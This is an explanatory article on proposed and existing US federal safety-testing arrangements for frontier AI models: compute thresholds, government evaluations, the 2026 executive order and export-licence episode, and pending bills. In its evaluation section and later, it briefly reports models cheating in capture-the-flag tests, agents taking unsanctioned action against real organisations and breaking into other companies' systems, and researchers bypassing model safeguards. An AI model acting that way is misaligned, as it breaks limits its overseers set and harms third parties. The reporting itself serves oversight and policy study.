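# Federal safety testing requirements for frontier AI models, and whether they bind only future systems

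## What is a federal safety testing requirement for frontier models?

A federal safety testing requirement is a US law that requires a company to test its most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, or to let someone else test them, at a set point in a model's life. These frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of December 2026, Congress is considering several such requirements but has enacted none. Supporters often describe them as forward-looking, meaning that they would apply only to models not yet built or released. Whether that description fits a given rule depends on when in a model's life the duty begins, how the law defines the models it covers, and what it requires.

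### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on selected material (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning), alternating this work with tests until the model meets its specification. Engineers then build the model into a product, or system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to the model GPT-5.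 After deployment, the developer releases updates, often through more fine-tuning, which doesn't require a new pre-training run.

The stages overlap in practice, and release is less decisive than it looks, because companies use their newest models internally before any customer sees them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, available inside the company from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. Much regulation doesn't cover this period of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the gap to product law, where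 duties begin when goods enter the market.

A model can also keep changing after it is announced. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that in April 2026 the model finished one simulated network attack in three of ten attempts and could not finish a second. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a copy saved later in development) with the same model name had finished the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

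A statute therefore has to specify a trigger, the event that brings a duty into force: starting to train a model, using it internally, releasing it, changing it, or continuing to offer it. The trigger depends largely on how the statute defines its terms. In the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, in essence, the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under this wording, it is unclear whether a developer that replaces a model with a stronger checkpoint without announcing it would have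 any new duties.

### What 10^26 operations means

American lawmakers usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, meaning that the law covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. They most often set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Reaching it would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, or less than twelve days on a hundred thousand such chips running continuously at full speed.

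The threshold of 10^26 operations goes back at least to 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that it would perhaps exceed the compute used to train any model up to then. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the same number that October, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the order inspired the thresholds in later state bills. Developers have since released models that exceed 10^26 operations. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer can push a model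 over the threshold by training it further.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability because it is convenient. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), engineers have fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before building a model, and data centre operators may be able to verify the figure independently. A company thus knows whether the law covers it before anyone has run a test. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. Developers can also reach frontier performance while staying below the threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques for this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute when the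 model answers. *The California Report* concluded that a compute threshold, if lawmakers use one at all, may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

A capability-based definition would measure performance directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Under such a definition, a developer cannot be sure whether a model qualifies until it has tested the finished version. A model also drops out of the class as its rivals overtake it, whereas a model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays above that threshold unless officials raise it. Companies' own safety policies often set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model gives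 novices meaningful help in creating known threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

### What an evaluation looks like

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and of how well its safeguards hold. To test for cyber risk, evaluators can have the model attack a mock target. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, joined UK AISI in testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and finished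 once, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so a full solve is evidence of danger to small, weakly defended systems but much weaker evidence of danger to a well-guarded bank. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 when the results came out, and the same method can be used before or after a model's release.

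In some biological tests, evaluators ask the model questions. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they asked another released Chinese model a private set of sensitive biology questions, both directly and with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). Automated graders scored whether it complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate, so the test measures safeguards more than knowledge. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. Measuring whether a model would actually help someone requires an uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with and without it. Delaney and colleagues describe one in virology, where Anthropic compared people using a helpful-only Mythos Preview with people using an older model and people using none.

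Loss-of-control tests check whether a model stays within limits set by people. UK AISI checked this during capture-the-flag exercises, which had clear rules and required a model to exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string of text. All five models in the study cheated in some runs, The Decoder reported, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Cheating in an exercise falls far short of escaping human control, but researchers worry about the tendency to break explicit limits to reach a goal. When UK AISI ran a different challenge 122 times, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

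### Who tests, and who decides

Public debate tends to conflate four arrangements that place very different demands on a company. The least demanding is testing by the developer itself. Most of the policies that METR compared already commit companies to scheduled evaluations, typically during training and both before and after deployment. A law can build on this practice by requiring each developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Under such a law, the company still runs the tests and judges the results.

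Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would examine the largest developers. An IVO would assess a company's framework, governance, monitoring and handling of detected risks. It might well want to see test results, but it would judge how the company manages risk, and a single model's score is only part of that.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, handles government testing. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with developers provide for evaluation before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of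 their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

Approval before release, or licensing, goes further than any of these because an authority can refuse to allow the release. A mandatory test does not necessarily include that power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that one proposed framework required a CAISI evaluation before release but gave CAISI no means to block the model, and let the developer release it if the agency missed a deadline. Such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill falls between mandatory testing and licensing. It would forbid developers from deploying models unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations, but complying with the programme does not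 necessarily mean passing its tests.

### Statutes, rules, orders and agreements

A requirement's legal form determines how hard it is to escape. A statute binds every company it covers until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule has similar force, but only within the authority that a statute gives the agency, and the agency must normally publish a draft and take public comments first. Congress can leave much of a requirement's substance to these rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's (2026) summary of the FRONTIER Act lists three sets of rules due within 180 days of enactment, including one that would define which changes to a model count as substantial.

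An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can compel a private company only where a statute already authorizes it, and a later president can withdraw it. President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for early government access to models, as CSIS notes. Voluntary agreements are weaker still, because a developer can decline to sign one without breaking the law.

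### The 2023 proposal

Many of these ideas appeared together in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that regulation had to cover a model's whole life because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, determined users get around safeguards, and models spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. Before release, the developer would assess the model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, have outside experts examine it, and use the findings to decide whether and how to deploy it. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. It would tighten safeguards if the risk had grown and remain able to withdraw the model at short notice. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk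 activities and warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those they feared, and they advised regulators to prepare for the next generation. However, the monitoring duties they proposed also applied to models already on the market, and the next generation has since been released. Millions of people already use frontier models, so any statute that Congress passes now raises the question of whether its testing duty covers existing models or only later ones.

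## Must developers submit models for federal testing today?

As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. The largest developers give the government early access under arrangements they may legally refuse. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, one of which had been on the market for only a few days, and Anthropic switched off both. Observers have disagreed since then about how free companies are to refuse in practice.

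### The reporting duty of 2023

For a little over a year, developers had a binding duty to report. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to describe its current and planned training runs, state who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour. The order gave no official the power to block a release over a bad result. It did not exempt finished models, since the clauses on weights and test results had no cut-off date, although few models, if any, had reached the threshold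 when the order was signed.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The rule would have covered models kept for internal use, because the training run itself triggered the duty to report.

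BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. That day he revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14148, without creating a new reporting requirement (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Klare reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) that Trump soon afterwards told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

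### Testing by agreement

The government's testing agreements continued after the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let NIST examine their major new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI, NIST's testing centre, in May 2026. These agreements let CAISI keep examining models after release, so they cover a longer period than the later executive order. But CAISI cannot stop a release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing anything about the tests.

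On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Many writers keep the old abbreviation. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in a story printed as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another printing of the same story. Developers that signed up for technical evaluation by a standards agency may now be dealing partly with the president's staff.

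### Why policy turned in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did much to end the administration's hands-off approach. The model could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The company gave it to selected partners and withheld it from the public.

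Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security before Mythos came out, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* AFP reported in The Peninsula's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) that concern over Mythos triggered the executive order that followed in June.

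President Trump planned to sign that order on May 21 but postponed it, objecting to "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The leaked draft, which Gizmodo obtained, would have let companies give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release. The order he signed on June 2 shortens that period to 30 days. The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

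### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 covers model testing and gives federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

Agencies must first create a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The definition is not based on training compute, biological risks or loss of control.

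The second task is to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The access period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although many news reports described it as coming before public release. Partners may get a model well before the public does, or the public may never get it, as with Mythos Preview. The order doesn't oblige the government to reach a conclusion within the access period.

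Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they keep any power they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. This makes the clause narrower than the express ban on a licensing regime that Sacks described. Section 5 also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the clause.

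The order has little effect on models already in use. Section 3(a) refers simply to "AI models", so the NSA could test a released model and designate it as covered. But the access arrangements in section 3(b) apply only before a model is released. The Biden order's reporting duty was not limited to that period.

### Step-changes and incremental versions

After the signing, Sacks said that participants in the discussions he had joined agreed the order would apply only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capability, such as Mythos. He said it would not apply to incremental versions of existing models, such as the move from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and that the government was not overseeing all new models.

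The order does not make this distinction. It requires a threshold, which is normally a fixed level of ability, whereas a step-change is a difference between one model and the last. Suppose the NSA set the threshold at completing a particular simulated attack. A model slightly better than its predecessor would be covered if the predecessor had narrowly failed. Every later version that could complete the attack would also be covered, however small the improvement. Sacks's reading would hold only if the NSA defined the threshold relative to earlier models or kept raising it. The order allows both approaches, since the agencies must "develop and maintain" the process, but it requires neither.

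His statement is evidence of what some participants intended, but it does not bind the NSA. By then he was an outside adviser, as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Because the threshold is secret, nobody outside the process can check whether officials adopted his view. Public reports suggest that they have looked beyond a single exceptional model. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 debut of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Neither case settles whether officials adopted his view, though, because a version number is a poor measure of how far a model has advanced.

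### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

Commentators who accepted that the order compels no company still disagreed about whether "voluntary" was a fair description. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it prepared the ground for a licensing regime. He objected most to the secrecy. Most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. Even so, he considered the order only a modest mistake.

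Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, was more favourable. He read section 3(c) as a proper rejection of compulsory licensing and thought the shorter access period gave developers more certainty. But he worried that the government has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its views on the trusted partners. Officials could use those gaps to favour one company over another. Still, Chilson thought the informal dealings before the order were already open to arbitrary treatment, so the order might be an improvement.

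Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, welcomed the order and worried less about licensing. He wanted CAISI to lead the work because it is a civilian body that tends to operate openly, and he warned that customers in Europe and elsewhere might distrust American models vetted by a spy agency. He thought the NSA could keep its test questions secret and let anyone submit a model to be scored. The order gives NIST only a consulting role.

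Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the system effectively a licensing regime, because a company that refused the president's request could expect consequences elsewhere. Even before the order, he said, officials had vetoed some proposals to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. He still preferred the order to doing nothing, and wanted Congress to turn it into a law.

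The disagreement is mostly about how much leverage the government has over developers. A company that sells to federal agencies has a commercial reason to cooperate, whatever the order requires. The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline. Both concerns could be right, for different companies. Within ten days of the order's signing, the Commerce Department showed how much leverage it was prepared to use.

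### The export-licence letter of June 2026

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

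The letter applied to existing models, which it named. Fable 5 had been available for only days, as the title of the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* indicates. The licence requirement formally applied only to exports and access from then on, but people who had been using Fable 5 lost access to it overnight.

The letter stemmed from a complaint about safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises press reports that a US company told senior officials researchers had bypassed the models' protections, giving access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. A senior official gave Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns as a further reason, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered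 export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The government was acting on a problem found in finished models, of a kind that pre-deployment testing may miss.

The legal basis was export law, and Executive Order 14409 played no formal part. The letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company it needs a licence because an item might otherwise reach foreign military intelligence. Both grounds are open to challenge, chiefly because it is uncertain whether a company "exports" a model when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that such a user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had previously treated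 cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay considers this reply weak because BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

Mayer Brown also points out that businesses have long relied on three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not in itself an export. It adds that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter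 covered foreigners of every nationality. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

Export law may also give some protection to products that are already public. The Harvard Law Review essay identifies an exception for widely distributed software and considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic. If courts accepted that defence, a model would become harder to control under export law once many people had it. That would favour government action before release, although the regulations were not written for that purpose.

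The licence requirement lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic had by then committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter's text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. At that point, no general rule defined which other models might receive the same treatment.

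### The August framework

The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, but it did not publish the framework. Observers had expected to see it because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official said that unclassified did not mean available to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not let attendees scan or photograph it, and companies afterwards had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

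All that is known of the contents therefore comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "State of the art" is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's account, because each new version of a leading company's best model could qualify, however small the advance.

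The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. This is the clearest protection for existing models in any of the administration's arrangements, but it covers the models that are hardest to withdraw. Anthropic cut off every user at once when it disabled Fable 5, which the developer of an open model cannot do because users hold their own copies.

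During the review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Following these terms would restrict a company's internal use of the model as well as delay its release, which goes beyond the text of the executive order. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more likely to hold for the released model, but leaves less time to fix what the reviewers find.

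The framework's legal basis is section 3(b) of the order, and the order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and laws. Unlike President Biden in 2023, President Trump did not use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to provide information. The Commerce Department's export powers do not depend on the framework, so a developer that stays out may still be unsure how the department would respond.

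### The SI Force and the December deadline

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, President Trump and technology executives also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. The companies agreed to use "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to try to prevent their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The president called the accord "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order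 and industry accord*, 2026).

Five days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The announcement, a social media post, did not specify any powers. On October 15 the group adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on cyber, biological and control risks, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

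The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

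No statute or regulation backs these dates. The task force coordinates federal agencies, and the accord is a set of promises that Semafor called "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Failing to hire an auditor by December 31 would embarrass a company and displease the White House, but it would not violate a federal testing law. The published commitments cover a company's controls and monitoring and do not exempt models released before a certain date, so an auditor could examine systems already in use if its contract allowed it.

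### Does the government approve releases in practice?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford make a stronger claim about current practice in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer. They wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They offered no evidence, but the events of June provide some. Anthropic announced on June 26 that the government had approved the deployment of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, describes a developer that limited its launch that day to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials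 who they were. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases.

In those weeks, officials had a say in who could use new models from two leading developers. They could enforce it through a licence requirement in Anthropic's case, and they made a request to the other developer. The evidence for a standing approval system in December is much weaker. Google's July announcement established only that the government had early access to its model, which does not show that release required approval. The August framework excludes open models, and it also appears to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. No published account of the framework describes an official using it to refuse a release.

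Transformer's description therefore fits June 2026 better than it fits the rules the administration has since adopted. After the Fable 5 episode, a developer may still wait for a sign of approval before launching its next model. Because the framework is unpublished and the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a release went ahead because officials agreed to it or because the 30 days had run out.

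## What would the bills before Congress require?

A statute would specify who tests a model, against what standard, and whether a bad result stops its release, all of which the administration now settles in private. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026. The most demanding proposals came later. None of these bills had become law by early December. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

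The three leading proposals are the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan revised in November; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing.

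| Proposal and status | Who tests | When | Standard | Who sees the results | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (introduced July 2026) | The developer; an IVO also assesses the largest companies | Developer before release; IVO reports at least every six months | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Department; the public, with redactions | IVO recommends corrections; Commerce can suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
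| MONITOR Act (introduced December 3, 2026) | IVOs | Before release | Conditions for federal approval | The authority that decides on approval | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Binding federal safety standards | The government, at first hand | Commerce can block release; fines for violations |
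| AI Risk Evaluation Act (introduced 2025) | Energy Department programme | Before deployment | None yet; the programme would inform later standards | Energy Department; Congress receives an analysis | No automatic ban; fines for skipping the programme |

### Size tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft published in June. That draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of transparency rules and private audits, according to LawAI, a legal research group. IAPP's *A View from DC* noted that the audits would come after training and that no agency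 could veto a release.

The July bill dropped the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and added an emergency power to suspend a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes it as still "a visibility bill at heart", which is fair because most of the bill concerns what companies must disclose and to whom.

Duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that has trained a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, must also publish a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire an IVO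 as well.

Developers in the lowest tier have to report little about safety. The release report must list the risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework and give their results. But smaller developers do not have to adopt a framework, so they could apparently comply without reporting any tests. If training costs fall, more companies will be able to pass 10^26 operations while spending less than $1 billion, so this gap will cover more developers.

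Large developers would face firmer duties but keep the main decisions. Under the House bill, a company chooses its own risk thresholds, assesses each model against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. Federal rules would set minimum requirements for this framework. The annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass easily if it met the federal minimum. The release report can appear on the same day as the model, so the public may not see any results before customers have access.

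### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate when a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the likelihood and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but the most natural reading is a comparison of expected values. On that reading, safeguards are adequate when B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss it would cause.

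Suppose a model is expected to produce $30 billion in benefits and carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a further safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected loss by $10 billion, and leave the benefits unchanged. The definition does not require the safeguard, because the benefits already exceed the risk. A common test in American negligence law would require it, because it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

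The definition therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It also does not specify whose benefits count. In this example, the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the disaster could harm people who never used the model. The text also does not specify whether an assessor should subtract benefits that a safer competing model already provides, which could change the result for a model that is only slightly better than its competitors.

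Weighing benefits is reasonable because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably prohibit every frontier model, and a fixed limit would require Congress to set a number for a risk that nobody can yet measure well. American drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials, whereas an IVO would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The regulator could make the test stricter through its minimum requirements for assessments.

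If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it without weighing its benefits.

### How the private assessors would work

Under the bill, each organisation applying for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate. Because the bill does not prescribe a single set of tests, methods could improve without a new statute. But each developer would pick and hire its own IVO, and might look for a lenient one.

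Several provisions work against that. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. The regulator can order a repeat assessment to check an IVO's findings. It must revoke the IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing its licence.

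Developers would have to give IVOs access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on internal use, and IVOs would have to note in each report any important limit on that access. The Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time as the developer. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy, and could not obtain the rest through a freedom-of-information request.

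When an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer must reply in writing with what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the corrections, but it requires the regulator to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply to failures such as denying access. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If a model failed the risk-benefit test without posing an imminent danger, only the future rules would determine whether the developer had to act.

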